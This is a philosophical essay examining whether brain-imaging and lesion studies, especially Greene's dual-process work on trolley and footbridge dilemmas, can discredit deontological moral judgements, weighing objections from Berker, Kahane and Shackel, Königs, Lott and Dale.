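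Greene's 2004 study sorted dilemmas by response time, which is a neutral measure but usually put the footbridge dilemma among the easy ones. For most volunteers, the comparison between utilitarian and deontological answers therefore left out the dilemma that had prompted the research. The Iowa team, which sorted dilemmas by how much people agreed about them, classed the case of the organ-stealing surgeon as low-conflict, although it is a standard example in arguments against utilitarianism.

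Greene's personal dilemmas also differed in how obvious an answer seemed. Kahane and Shackel had 18 people without philosophical training judge nine of these dilemmas. In three, neither answer was clearly the intuitive one, and in a fourth, the utilitarian answer was the intuitive one.

They propose sorting dilemmas by content, with philosophers as judges. This doesn't require the philosophers to take sides, since two of them can agree that the footbridge dilemma sets five lives against a duty not to harm while disagreeing about whether to push. An experiment can therefore take account of a dilemma's content and stay neutral about which answer is right. But because it is neutral, its results can't show which answer is right.

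The wording of the question matters too. Greene's volunteers judged whether an act was "appropriate", which might mean permitted or required. Someone who thinks that pushing and refusing are both permitted disagrees with utilitarians but gives the same answer. In a 2006 study by Schaich Borg and colleagues, 69% of people said that acts like pushing the man were wrong, which suggests that about 31% thought them permissible, but only 8% said they would do them. The remaining 23% might be squeamish, or might think that pushing is optional.

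Even the word "override" is ambiguous. Kahane and Shackel, in *Methodological Issues in the Scientific Study of Moral Judgement*, an earlier version of the same article, describe two people who feel an aversion to pushing one person to save five but decide to push anyway. One dismisses the aversion as morally meaningless, as a utilitarian should. The other reasons like a deontologist, taking the aversion as a sign of a real duty not to harm, which saving five lives outweighs. All the evidence for cognitive control over emotion fits both people, so the control process is not necessarily correcting an error and might be weighing one duty against another.

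### Emotion

Berker describes three arguments that he finds tempting but bad. He doesn't think Greene and Singer rest their main case on them, but he suspects that both sometimes rely on the arguments' rhetorical force.

The simplest argument is that deontological answers come from emotion and utilitarian answers from reasoning, so only the utilitarian ones deserve any weight. This can be made much more plausible. We already distrust verdicts reached in rage or panic, because strong feelings narrow people's attention and are slow to change when the facts do. Greene compares the emotions behind deontological answers to alarms, and a smoke alarm responds to burnt toast in the same way as to a house fire. Deliberate reasoning, by contrast, can in principle take account of anything that matters.

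Berker objects that the argument needs a reason to think judgements based on emotion are less reliable, and that a long philosophical tradition treats emotions as a way of finding out what matters. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane suggest that this might work through the amygdala, which helps direct attention to features that people have learned to associate with threats or broken norms, and the vmPFC, which helps people weigh those features together. In a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, volunteers could give up money to spare someone painful shocks. Activity in the vmPFC was associated with helping, and activity in the dlPFC with keeping the money. If we assume that it's good to help, the supposedly emotional region looks better here. That assumption doesn't come from the scans either, although few people would reject it.

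Slower judgement is not necessarily better. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane mention someone who takes a while to decide whether it's permissible to push a man off a footbridge just for fun, and the delay would be a bad sign.

I think Greene's best reply would be to drop the complaint about emotion and keep the one about inflexibility. Kahane and Shackel note that virtually all deontologists accept that some number of lives can outweigh the duty not to harm, and many would permit killing one person to save a thousand. Flexibility is therefore about as neutral a standard as one could hope for, since someone who refused to kill one person no matter how many lives were at stake would be ignoring something that both sides usually think matters.

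But there is little evidence that ordinary refusals are so rigid. Even people who refuse while distracted seem to notice how many lives are at stake. Some of the most rigid refusals came from the South African patients with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which suggests that this part of a supposedly emotional structure helps people to be flexible.

Greene also wants to discredit deontological *theories*, and *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* sets out the two further claims he needs for this: that the emotional reactions are an unsound basis for a theory, and that deontological theories are essentially rationalisations of those reactions. The article objects that the reactions don't predict what the theories say. In one of Greene's impersonal dilemmas, you could hire a black-market surgeon to kidnap a stranger and remove his eye for your benefit. Ninety-seven per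 cent of people said no, as most deontological theories would, even though Greene holds that impersonal dilemmas trigger little or no emotional alarm.

### Shortcuts

Psychologists know a lot about fast judgement in areas where they can check the answers. When people estimate probabilities, they often follow a *heuristic*, a simple rule that uses little information, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that this leads to predictable errors. If the emotional processes behind moral judgements work the same way, they might follow rules like "don't shove people", which are useful in almost every situation but give the wrong answer in the footbridge case.

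Berker's main objection is that we can't call a moral reaction a sloppy shortcut to the moral truth unless we already have some idea of what that truth is. Kahneman and Tversky could call their subjects' answers errors because they knew the right ones. Berker adds that utilitarian judgements probably use shortcuts too, since nobody works out all the consequences of turning a trolley.

Shortcuts can also be accurate. You can tell whether a whole number is divisible by three by adding up its digits and checking whether the total is divisible by three. The digits of 471 add up to 12, so 471 is divisible by three. We can prove that this rule always works.

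The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that in the real world simple rules often do better than trying to calculate the best outcome. He thinks this applies to morality too, because consequences are too complicated to calculate and goods such as health and freedom have no common measure. But as Bruni and colleagues describe his view, the same rule can lead to good or bad decisions in different surroundings. "Accept the default" makes people organ donors in countries where donation is the default. "Do what most people do" produces racist behaviour in a racist society. Gigerenzer has to rely on moral views about organ donation and racism to call the first result good and the second bad, and although most of us share those views, they aren't findings about heuristics.

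The argument from shortcuts has some merit. If a process uses simple rules in every area where we can check, it's reasonable to expect that it uses them in morality too. I don't think this begs the question, since it concerns how the process works and not whether its answers are right. But a process that uses little information isn't necessarily unreliable. A judge who ignores the defendant's skin colour uses less information and judges better for it. Whether a simple rule against killing people by shoving them is a defect depends on whether the information it leaves out should count.

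### Evolution

Greene and Singer both explain our reaction to the footbridge case in evolutionary terms. Our ancestors lived in small groups where violence meant hitting, pushing or strangling, and a strong aversion to such acts helped them live together and reproduce. They could not save distant strangers by giving up a little money, or kill someone with a switch, so no comparable emotion evolved for those cases. On this account, we would feel the aversion whether or not pushing is wrong.

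Berker replies that our tendency to judge by consequences presumably evolved too, either directly or as a by-product of something else. So did our abilities in mathematics and science. Singer hopes to separate the moral judgements that we owe to evolution and culture from those with a rational basis, but a judgement could easily belong to both groups.

The philosophers Richard Joyce and Sharon Street have developed more careful versions of the argument, which rely on the claim that moral beliefs could have helped our ancestors to reproduce without being true. Someone who believed there were two lions in the grass and acted accordingly was more likely to survive only because there really were lions there. But someone who believed that she ought to look after her children had more surviving descendants whether or not there was any moral fact about it. So evolution gives us some reason to trust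 our beliefs about lions, but not our beliefs about duties.

If the evolutionary argument works, it undermines far more than the refusal to push. Joyce concludes that none of our moral judgements is justified. Street concludes only that all our value judgements would be unjustified if certain forms of *moral realism* were true. On these views, moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. Utilitarians rely on the judgement that suffering is bad, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation. An evolutionary argument that undermines the deontologist's premises is therefore likely to undermine the utilitarian's too.

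To protect her own judgements from this argument, a utilitarian has to show that they come from a source that evolution made reliable. Derek Parfit's defence of moral knowledge in general offers one way to do this. He argued that we assess moral claims with the same rational capacity that we use for logic, and that evolution would have favoured accuracy in that capacity. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane doubt this because the studies of patients and psychopaths suggest that people's moral judgements depend heavily on their emotional sensibilities. Even if Parfit were right, the utilitarian would still have to show that this capacity favours pushing. Berker also points out that by this stage the argument is about what evolution would favour, and can be made without brain scans.

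A more modest evolutionary argument is that our reactions may have been good guides to right and wrong in the conditions in which they evolved, but may mislead us in new ones. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane think Singer conflates this with the other evolutionary argument. For example, a dislike of shoving people would have been a good guide when shoving hardly ever saved anyone, but would mislead us in the footbridge case, where it saves lives. This argument avoids general scepticism because it assumes that the reaction once tracked something that matters. But it also assumes that what matters is the overall harm, and a deontologist will say that the dislike tracked a duty not to attack people, which still holds on the footbridge.

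Evolution may not have given us these rules in any detail. Nichols and colleagues (2016) showed that children could learn them from very little feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child is scolded five times, always for causing damage and never for letting it happen. If the rule covered both, and half of all scoldings were for letting damage happen, the chance of this pattern would be (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If the rule covered only causing damage, the pattern would be certain. So the child can reasonably conclude, without being told, that the rule covers only causing damage.

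Learning in this way is rational, but that doesn't make the rule correct. As Demaree-Cotton and Kahane say, a distinction we picked up from what others happened to condemn might deserve no more trust than one we got from evolution. If we instead learned which acts tend to go with a callous character, as Peter Railton suggests, our reactions may be based partly on something morally important.

### What brain damage could show

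Some people think vmPFC damage removed an emotional bias, and that the patients are willing to push because they are thinking clearly. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane favour the opposite interpretation, that the patients accept more sacrifices because they no longer register everything that matters morally.

Both readings are possible because losing a feeling can make judgement better or worse. Imagine that a brain injury takes away all of a man's fear. He becomes more accurate about the dangers of flying, which he used to exaggerate, and less accurate about the dangers of motorcycling, which he used to judge correctly. Accident statistics let us tell the improvement from the deterioration, but there are no such statistics for the footbridge case. Those who say the patients are free of bias are assuming that the aversion to pushing distorts judgement, while those who say they are impaired are assuming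 that it informs judgement.

Some evidence for the impairment reading doesn't depend on this assumption. People with vmPFC damage are less accurate than others at reading emotions from faces and voices, on tests that have known answers. Many also make decisions in their own lives that, according to Berker, are disastrous by almost any plausible standard. He thinks this is awkward for Greene and Singer, who cite these patients as evidence for the dual-process theory and then, in effect, advise us to judge more as the patients do.

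I find this only moderately persuasive. It's a good reason not to treat the patients as moral experts, and it refutes the idea that they are ordinary people with one bias removed. But a dilemma on a screen gives them the facts, and they don't have to read the heavy man's face, so someone who is bad at running a business can still be right about a trolley case.

The reading on which the patients have lost a bias has its own difficulty, which is their readiness to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Kahane and Shackel point out that fairness and retribution are typical deontological concerns, so if we inferred moral outlooks from such tendencies, we would have to say that the same injury made people both more utilitarian and more deontological. (In Kahane and Shackel's earlier version, a footnote concedes that a strict utilitarian might not care, since the experimenter keeps whatever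 the players turn down.)

Brain damage doesn't always push people towards utilitarian answers. People with vmPFC injuries accept more sacrifices, but people with basolateral amygdala injuries refuse more. If the first finding is a reason to distrust acceptance, the second is a reason to distrust refusal. Some injury can probably produce almost any answer, so the fact that an injury produces an answer isn't in itself evidence against it.

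### Errors that both sides can recognise

Some faults in a judgement are faults on any moral theory, and people can look for them without first deciding whether it is right to push the man. One is getting the facts wrong. In a 2009 study by Greene and his colleagues, people who wouldn't assume that pushing the man was certain to save the five were more likely to call it unacceptable. Berker suggests that many participants were, in effect, judging different cases. Researchers can find this out by asking people what they think would happen, which is more informative than scanning their brains and much cheaper.

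Inconsistency is another sign of error in moral judgement. Suppose that 100 people answer the same dilemma twice, in two wordings that describe exactly the same facts, and 20 of them change their answer. If the dilemma has a right answer, each of those 20 got it wrong once, whichever answer is right. Researchers can then check whether activity in some brain region is different in people who change their answers, much as they could compare brain activity during correct and incorrect sums. Inconsistency is only a partial substitute for knowing the right answers, though, because people can be consistently wrong, like someone who always forgets to carry the one when adding.

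Kahane and Shackel describe the results of a 2008 study by Moore and colleagues that measured something similar. People with greater working memory were more consistent in their overall pattern of choices and more willing to accept killing someone who was going to die anyway. But working memory made no significant difference to choices in straightforward personal dilemmas. So the best evidence that greater reasoning capacity makes people more consistent doesn't show that it makes them more utilitarian about the footbridge dilemma.

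It also matters whether the two cases are morally the same. Cushman and colleagues (2012) found more activity in the dlPFC when people condemned harmful omissions, perhaps because they were trying to treat acts and omissions alike. Treating them alike is consistent if they are morally equivalent, but a mistake if Foot is right that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

Brain data are most useful for detecting faults that people can't report, such as lapses of attention and failures to understand a story. When researchers disrupt the right TPJ, volunteers make less use of what a character believed, even though the belief is explicit in the story. A volunteer who excuses a would-be poisoner may have failed to take in that she thought the powder was poison. He would then have misunderstood the story, which is an error on any moral theory. Or he may have taken it in and decided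 that only the outcome matters, which is a debatable moral view. Since his answer is the same in both cases, questions about the story would help to distinguish them. The pattern of activity in the TPJ could help further if researchers had already established what it looks like when people understand the same sort of story.

Berker imagines the most favourable case for neuroscience, in which a brain region that is active whenever we make some blatant error in logic is also active whenever we have a certain moral intuition, such as that killing babies is wrong. He would still trust the intuition unless he could find the same logical confusion in it. If he did find it, the confusion would be the reason to give up the intuition, and the scan would only have been a hint about where to look, like a friend's suggestion to try a particular theorem in a proof.

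That seems right about infanticide, where we are far more confident in the intuition than in anything we could infer from a scan. I think it's slightly too strong as a general rule. If a friend who knows my work told me that I was at the sort of step where I usually make mistakes, I would be less sure of the step until I had checked it. A scan could lower our confidence in a shaky moral intuition in the same way, if it showed activity in a region that is active during a particular kind of error and rarely at other times. None of the regions in the moral studies is nearly that selective.

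## Whether brain data can discredit judgements by showing what they respond to

The arguments from emotion, shortcuts and evolution are meant to discredit a verdict by identifying the kind of process that produced it. A more promising argument is based on which features of a case change people's verdicts. Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, gives the example of juries in death penalty cases. If research shows that race affects their decisions, and we think it shouldn't, we can conclude that juries sometimes decide badly, even if we can't say which decisions were wrong.

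Peter Singer, in a 2005 article, and Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), used an argument of this kind against refusing to push the man off the footbridge. Berker reconstructs it in four steps:

1. The emotional process behind deontological answers responds to whether a harm is "up close and personal".
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal doesn't matter morally.
3. So the emotional process behind deontological answers responds to something that doesn't matter morally.
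4. So deontological answers, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no weight.

Step 2 is the moral premise that Singer and Greene both admit they need. Singer thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing has existed for a million years or only two hundred. In a passage quoted in Königs (2018), *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, Greene imagines a friend phoning from the tracks for advice, and says nobody would reply that it depends on whether he has to push someone or can use a switch.

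### Personal force

Step 1 is an empirical claim, and Greene no longer defends the "me hurt you" test that he first used to support it. His team replaced that test with one based on *personal force*, which a person uses when the force that hits the victim comes from the person's own muscles. Pushing a man with a pole counts. Shooting him doesn't, because the force comes from an explosion, and neither does pulling a lever that drops a weight on him, because the force comes from gravity.

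For *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one of four versions of the footbridge dilemma.

| How the man falls | Agent stands next to him | Agent touches him | Agent's muscles push him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes |
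| Agent opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | Yes | No | No |
| Agent opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No |

People rated how morally acceptable the act was on a nine-point scale. Neither touching the man nor standing next to him made a significant difference. But people found the trapdoor with the nearby switch more acceptable than the pole, by 0.4 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read about the trapdoor would give the higher rating about 61% of the time (assuming bell-shaped ratings), compared with 50% if force made no difference.

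An online experiment asked 91 people about a speedboat that can reach five drowning swimmers only if it sheds a passenger who can't swim. On a scale where 1 means forbidden and 4 means permissible, the average rating was 2.28 for pushing him overboard by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbles off the back. People judged the act worse when it involved muscle force, but even without force the average rating was on the forbidden side of permissible.

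In all of these stories, the agent uses the victim's death or removal as a means of saving the others. To test whether force also matters when the harm is a side effect, the team sorted 19 dilemmas from an earlier study into four groups and compared their average ratings on the same seven-point scale.

| | Muscle force | No muscle force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| Harm is a side effect | 4.53 | 4.25 |

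Force lowered the ratings when the harm was a means, but made no significant difference when it was a side effect. A new experiment with 366 people found a similar pattern. In one version, a man must run across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and will knock a workman off on the way. In another, he has to push the workman aside first. People objected more to the push than to the collision, though the workman dies in both.

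The two sets of results differ on whether using someone as a means matters when no muscle force is involved. In the 19 dilemmas it did (3.58 against 4.25). But in the new experiment, people judged two versions of Thomson's loop case about equally, one in which the man's body stops the trolley and one in which a weight behind him does. Hauser and colleagues had found a difference between these versions in 2007. Greene and colleagues attribute that difference to the earlier study's wording, which called the man a "heavy object" in only one version.

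These results are awkward for both sides. Many deontologists accept the *doctrine of double effect*, the view that a harm we intend is harder to justify than one we merely foresee, and they often support it by appealing to our reactions to cases. If those reactions also depend on whether the force came from the agent's own muscles, they provide weaker support. But the reactions do depend partly on whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and Greene can't call that irrelevant without assuming that deontologists are wrong.

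### Berker's objections

Berker raises four objections to the argument, saving the most serious for last.

To say what deontological answers respond to, Greene needs a description that covers the cases people reject and leaves out the ones they accept. Philosophers working on the trolley problem have looked for one for decades without success. The "me hurt you" test drew on Thomson's 1985 proposal, and Kamm originally used the lazy Susan case against Thomson. Berker expects replacements for the test to have similar trouble. He points out that the 2009 study didn't test whether people object as strongly to forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint, threatening his family, or tricking him into stepping backwards. If they do, muscle force can't be the whole explanation.

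This objection is strong against dismissing deontological answers altogether, but weaker against the claim that muscle force is one of several things that affect them. Researchers can show that race affects juries without a complete theory of how juries decide.

Even if we correctly describe what a judgement responds to, that feature might turn out to be morally important. Berker accuses Greene of playing a "shell game" with the word "personal". When Greene sorts the dilemmas, "personal" means that they pass the "me hurt you" test, but when he argues that personalness doesn't matter, it means only that the harm is up close. It's easy to agree that closeness is irrelevant, but much harder to agree that it makes no difference whether you create a threat or redirect one, which the test also covers. Muscle force avoids this problem, because Greene's team measured the same thing that he calls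 irrelevant. Berker says that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters whether you harm someone with your bare hands or from a distance.

His next objection is that a similar argument may work against utilitarian answers, because they may ignore things that matter. One example is the *separateness of persons*, the idea that a benefit to one person doesn't cancel out another person's loss. Königs gives a more concrete example where the one person on the side track is your own child. Someone who turns the trolley as readily as if a stranger were there seems to have ignored something relevant. If we discount refusals for responding to irrelevant features, we should also discount acceptances for ignoring relevant ones, and we are back to arguing about which features are relevant.

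Berker's most important objection is that the brain data do no work. This is easy to test by deleting the emotional process from the argument:

1. Deontological answers respond to whether a harm is up close and personal.
2. Whether a harm is up close and personal doesn't matter morally.
3. So deontological answers respond to something that doesn't matter morally.

The argument is as good as it was before. It would also be unaffected if one mental faculty produced both kinds of answer, or if the aversion to pushing had no evolutionary history. If we instead keep the brain data and remove the evidence about closeness, we know that refusals go with activity in regions linked to emotion, and we believe that closeness doesn't matter. We can't conclude anything about refusals from this, because we have no evidence connecting them with closeness. To draw a conclusion from the brain data alone, we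 would have to add that emotional judgements are unreliable, which is the argument Berker had already rejected.

The history of the research supports him. The best evidence for step 1 comes from the 2009 experiments, which used questionnaires, not scanners. Greene can fairly say that the scans had made it seem worth finding out what triggers the emotion, but the argument doesn't need to mention them.

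### A premise that deontologists accept

Berker concluded that the argument doesn't advance the debate between deontologists and utilitarians, because it depends on disputed views about what matters. Kumar and Campbell (2012), in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*, pointed out an important difference between Greene's argument and the opposite argument against utilitarians. Greene's argument uses a premise that his opponents accept, since deontologists agree that muscle force doesn't matter morally. The opposite argument begs the question, because utilitarians don't agree that it matters in itself whose child is on the track.

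Königs thinks this shows that Berker was unfair, since an argument from shared premises does advance the debate. He adds that the opposite argument still has some force. Many people feel strongly that utilitarians leave out things that matter, and this remains a problem even though utilitarians deny it.

But the shared premise supports a weaker conclusion than Greene wanted. If muscle force were the only difference between turning the trolley and pushing the man, we should treat the two alike, but we could do that by accepting both or by rejecting both. Kumar and Campbell think that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to justify judging the cases differently but doesn't discredit deontology. Thomson, after all, came to believe that the passer-by may not turn the trolley, for reasons unrelated to muscle force.

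Greene accepts this point. Dale (2020) reports in *Neurons and normativity* that Greene asks whether we are "oversensitive to personal force" in the footbridge case or not sensitive enough in the switch case. The push may alarm us too much, or the switch may make killing feel too easy. Dale and Gawronski (2022) conclude in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that the sound version of the argument shows only that judgements about trolley cases are somewhat unreliable.

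The real cases also differ in other ways, so even the demand to treat them alike is too strong. People were lukewarm about the trapdoor, rating it about 5 out of 9 on average. A deontologist can therefore accept that muscle force makes pushing seem somewhat worse than it is, and still think it wrong to drop a man onto the track.

Greene does use the dual-process theory when he argues that utilitarian answers aren't open to the same kind of attack. He says that people who give utilitarian answers consciously apply a principle, whereas those who give deontological answers follow automatic reactions and often can't say what triggered them. If so, evidence that automatic reactions are erratic would count only against deontology.

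Königs doesn't find this convincing, and there are at least two reasons to doubt it. Bago and De Neys's results suggest that people often reach utilitarian answers intuitively. Consciously applying a principle can also leave out something relevant. If it matters that your own child is on the side track, "save the most lives" leaves that out, however carefully you apply it.

De Neys (2020) thinks in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* that a more general mistake makes this sort of reply attractive. Psychologists who study logic and probability have tended to associate deliberate thinking with correct answers. On the dual-process theory, utilitarian answers are deliberate, so it's tempting to infer that they are correct. De Neys argues that both ideas are wrong.

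### Greene's direct route

In his 2014 article, Greene distinguishes two ways science can matter in ethics. In the *direct route*, evidence about what a judgement responds to gives us a reason to doubt that judgement. The jury example is a simple case, but he admits that it only helps us apply values we already hold, so he adds an example meant to challenge people's values.

Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart. They meet as adults, fall in love, and take precautions against having children. Many people feel that this is wrong. Suppose the feeling evolved to prevent birth defects. There is no such risk here, and Greene says we shouldn't condemn the couple if we have no other reason to.

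Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science*, argues that the evolutionary explanation of our feeling about incest has no bearing on whether we should condemn it. If we can give a good reason to condemn incest in general, such as the damage it does to family relationships, the origin of our feeling doesn't affect that reason. If we can't, we should probably stop condemning it, whatever scientists discover about the feeling. Science might prompt us to ask for a reason, but Joe and Jane's story does that just as well.

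This seems right about beliefs that need further support, but it is doubtful that all moral beliefs do. Most people would struggle to give a deeper reason for thinking that suffering is bad, yet they still believe it. If we rely on a strong conviction for which we can give no further reason, we have to ask whether convictions of that kind deserve trust, and facts about their origin can help answer that. Assessing Greene's example then means weighing the strength of the feeling against the strength of the evidence for its evolutionary origin.

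Lott does accept one use for the science, which is to show that our judgements respond to factors we ourselves regard as irrelevant, such as personal force.

### The indirect route

Greene calls his second argument the *indirect route*. He compares the mind to a camera, in which emotional responses are the automatic settings and controlled reasoning is the manual mode, which can cope with situations the manufacturer didn't foresee. The argument runs as follows:

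1. Automatic responses tend to support deontological answers, and controlled reasoning tends to support utilitarian ones.
2. On unfamiliar problems, we should rely less on automatic responses and more on controlled reasoning.
3. Trolley cases and many public controversies, such as climate change and global poverty, are unfamiliar problems.
4. So on those problems we should trust utilitarian answers more than deontological ones.

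Greene supports step 2 by arguing that automatic responses work well only if trial and error has shaped them. We might have inherited the results through our genes, as with a fear of snakes, or through our culture, as with a fear of guns. Or we might have learned from our own mistakes, as when a child touches a hot stove. Without such trial and error, Greene says, it would take a "cognitive miracle" for our automatic responses to be reliable.

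The indirect route does better on the deletion test than the argument about closeness did, because without a claim about mental processes, nothing connects unfamiliar problems with utilitarian answers. But the argument needs psychology, not neuroscience in particular. Scans and patient studies are only part of the evidence for step 1, and experiments with distracting tasks would support it just as well if their results fit it.

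They mostly haven't, and Greene himself has given up the contrast between fast and slow processes. Dale and Gawronski also argue that research with the CNI model contradicts step 1. Greene could fall back on the claim that emotion and reasoning make separate contributions, which the patient studies support better. But the indirect route also needs deontological answers to come from responses that lack the right kind of training, and the patient studies don't show that.

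### What counts as an unfamiliar problem

Greene defines an unfamiliar problem as one with which we have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". Dale argues that this definition can't be made precise enough to support a conclusion about ethics. Greene's own example is someone learning to drive, but a new driver can already judge distances and read signs, and has probably spent years as a passenger. Every problem draws on some existing skills and is also slightly new, because no two situations are quite the same. So Greene needs to say how much novelty makes a problem unfamiliar, and Dale can't find a good place to draw the line.

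Brain activity won't provide a test of whether a problem is familiar, because the regions in Greene's two systems have too many other functions. Familiarity also depends on the person. Climate change might be very familiar to someone whose parents were climate scientists and new to her friend.

Greene suggests that we might recognise unfamiliar problems by the fact that people disagree about what to do without disagreeing about the facts. Dale objects that people disagree about familiar problems too. He finds a better suggestion in Greene's book *Moral Tribes*, which distinguishes conflicts within a group from conflicts between groups. Evolution probably equipped us to handle conflicts within a group but not conflicts between groups. But most cultures now have their own ways of thinking about relations with outsiders, so Dale doubts that conflicts between groups are still unfamiliar. Defining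 unfamiliar problems as conflicts between groups would also leave out the footbridge dilemma, in which all the potential victims are railway workmen and nobody is an outsider.

Dale concludes that the argument fails because Greene can't say when we should prefer controlled reasoning. That seems too strong, since many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. Insurers charge inexperienced drivers more without knowing exactly when a driver becomes experienced, and Greene could likewise say that our trust in a reaction should increase with the amount of relevant experience that has shaped it.

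Greene also has an answer to the point about people who have thought a lot about climate change. Trial and error requires us to find out when we were wrong, and we may not find that out just by discussing a subject. Someone can argue about global poverty for decades without learning whether her first reaction was mistaken.

However, this answer raises a deeper problem, which is how anyone learns that a moral reaction was mistaken. A child learns about stoves because a burn shows her that she made a mistake. The equivalent for a moral reaction might be that somebody got hurt, that other people disapproved, or that the person later felt guilty. Utilitarians will favour the first, but deontologists will say that an act can be wrong even when everything turns out well, so counting only injuries would train our reactions badly. Dale raises a version of this worry when he asks whether a mental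 system that forms accurate beliefs about the world is also reliable about morality. We would need to settle that before we could say which moral reactions have had enough training, and this is again the problem of the independent standard.

Even if our automatic responses are poor guides to an unfamiliar problem, controlled reasoning is a better guide only if it starts from good premises. According to Königs, Greene grants that utilitarianism also depends on intuitions, though he thinks they concern general principles and differ psychologically from intuitions about particular acts. A deontologist could ask what experience has taught us that these principles are correct.

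### Whether deontological philosophers are rationalising

An obvious objection to the indirect route is that deontological philosophers do a lot of controlled reasoning. Greene replies that they mostly use it to justify what they already feel.

The idea goes back to *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, where Greene describes an experiment in which people chose from a row of tights. They explained their choices by the knit or the sheerness, but all the pairs were identical, and people tended to prefer those on the right. He also imagines a woman called Alice, who says she chooses partners for their wit and kindness, although everyone she likes turns out to be over six foot four. If deontologists' judgements depended only on whether a harm was up close and personal, their theories would be rationalisations, like Alice's explanations.

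Lott points out that Greene's 2014 article uses a different comparison without saying so. Greene now accepts that people's judgements respond partly to whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Unlike Alice, a deontologist who says so is therefore right about at least one thing that affects her judgement. His new charge is that philosophers adjust their principles to fit their intuitions.

Greene's evidence is an experiment in which philosophers and other people judged cases like the switch and the footbridge in different orders. The order affected both groups' judgements, but only the philosophers were more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they had seen a case like the switch first. Greene concludes that the doctrine summarises their reactions and doesn't justify them.

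Lott agrees that fitting our reactions is not enough to justify the doctrine. But he thinks we can see this without any psychology, and that Greene ignores the justifications philosophers have offered. Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats him as material for the agent's plans, which is a bad way for free and equal people to treat one another. Ralph Wedgwood argued that the more our agency is involved in producing a bad result, the stronger our reasons against it, and that our agency is more involved when we intend the result. If either argument succeeds, the doctrine has a justification, and it doesn't matter that our automatic responses agree with it. If all such arguments fail, we should be suspicious of the doctrine whatever our automatic responses are.

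Lott considers the reply that automatic responses may also make Quinn's ideal of free and equal people seem attractive. He correctly answers that no experiment shows this, but that doesn't make such arguments immune to this kind of doubt. Few philosophical arguments simply succeed or fail, and when we find one fairly convincing, our confidence depends on how well we weigh its strengths and weaknesses. A juror may have respectable reasons for her verdict. But if she learns that jurors who give those reasons convict more often when the defendant is black, she should recheck her reasoning and be less confident in it, even though the reasons never mention race. The order experiment gives philosophers who endorse double effect a similar reason for caution.

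The experiment is as good a reason for caution about utilitarian answers to the same cases as about reactions that favour deontology, because the order in which someone reads two stories is irrelevant on any moral theory.

### What scans could add

In the last section of his article, Berker allows that neuroscience could help indirectly. Suppose that a brain region becomes active when people judge a certain group of dilemmas, and that outside morality it helps people to tell intended actions from accidents. Researchers might then check whether intention sets those dilemmas apart. The region might do something different in moral cases, so its activity would be only a clue, but one that could help to defend the judgements as well as to discredit them. Once we know what the judgements respond to, the scan has no further role, and we have to decide whether that feature matters morally.

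The right TPJ comes closest to Berker's example, because Koster-Hale's study found different patterns of activity there for intended and accidental harm. But psychologists already knew that intention affects moral judgement, so the scans did not provide the first clue.

Scans would be more useful if a feature affected people's judgements in two opposite ways. Suppose, for illustration, that using a pole instead of bare hands makes the push seem one point more acceptable, because there is no touching, and one point less acceptable, because it looks planned. The ratings would be the same for both, and a questionnaire study would find no effect. If a scan showed that people responded differently to the two stories, researchers would know to look for hidden influences. They could then write new stories that vary touching and planning separately, and use ordinary ratings to measure the effect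 of each.

Scans might also distinguish people who give the same answer for different reasons, which ratings and response times can't do reliably. Two people might both agree to push the man, but one reacts strongly to the use of muscle force and sets that reaction aside, while the other never reacts. Greene's argument supports the first person's way of judging, because that person recognises an irrelevant influence and corrects for it. The second person's answer might only reflect indifference to the man's death.

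Researchers could attempt this by scanning people while they judge the pole and trapdoor versions, and measuring how much more the amygdala responds to the pole in people who accept both acts. This is a reasonable place to start because Shenhav and Greene found that amygdala activity tracks how bad an act feels. However, the amygdala also responds to how vivid or surprising a story is, so the researchers would first have to show, with a separate set of stories, that they could tell a response to muscle force from a response to a more gripping description of the fall.
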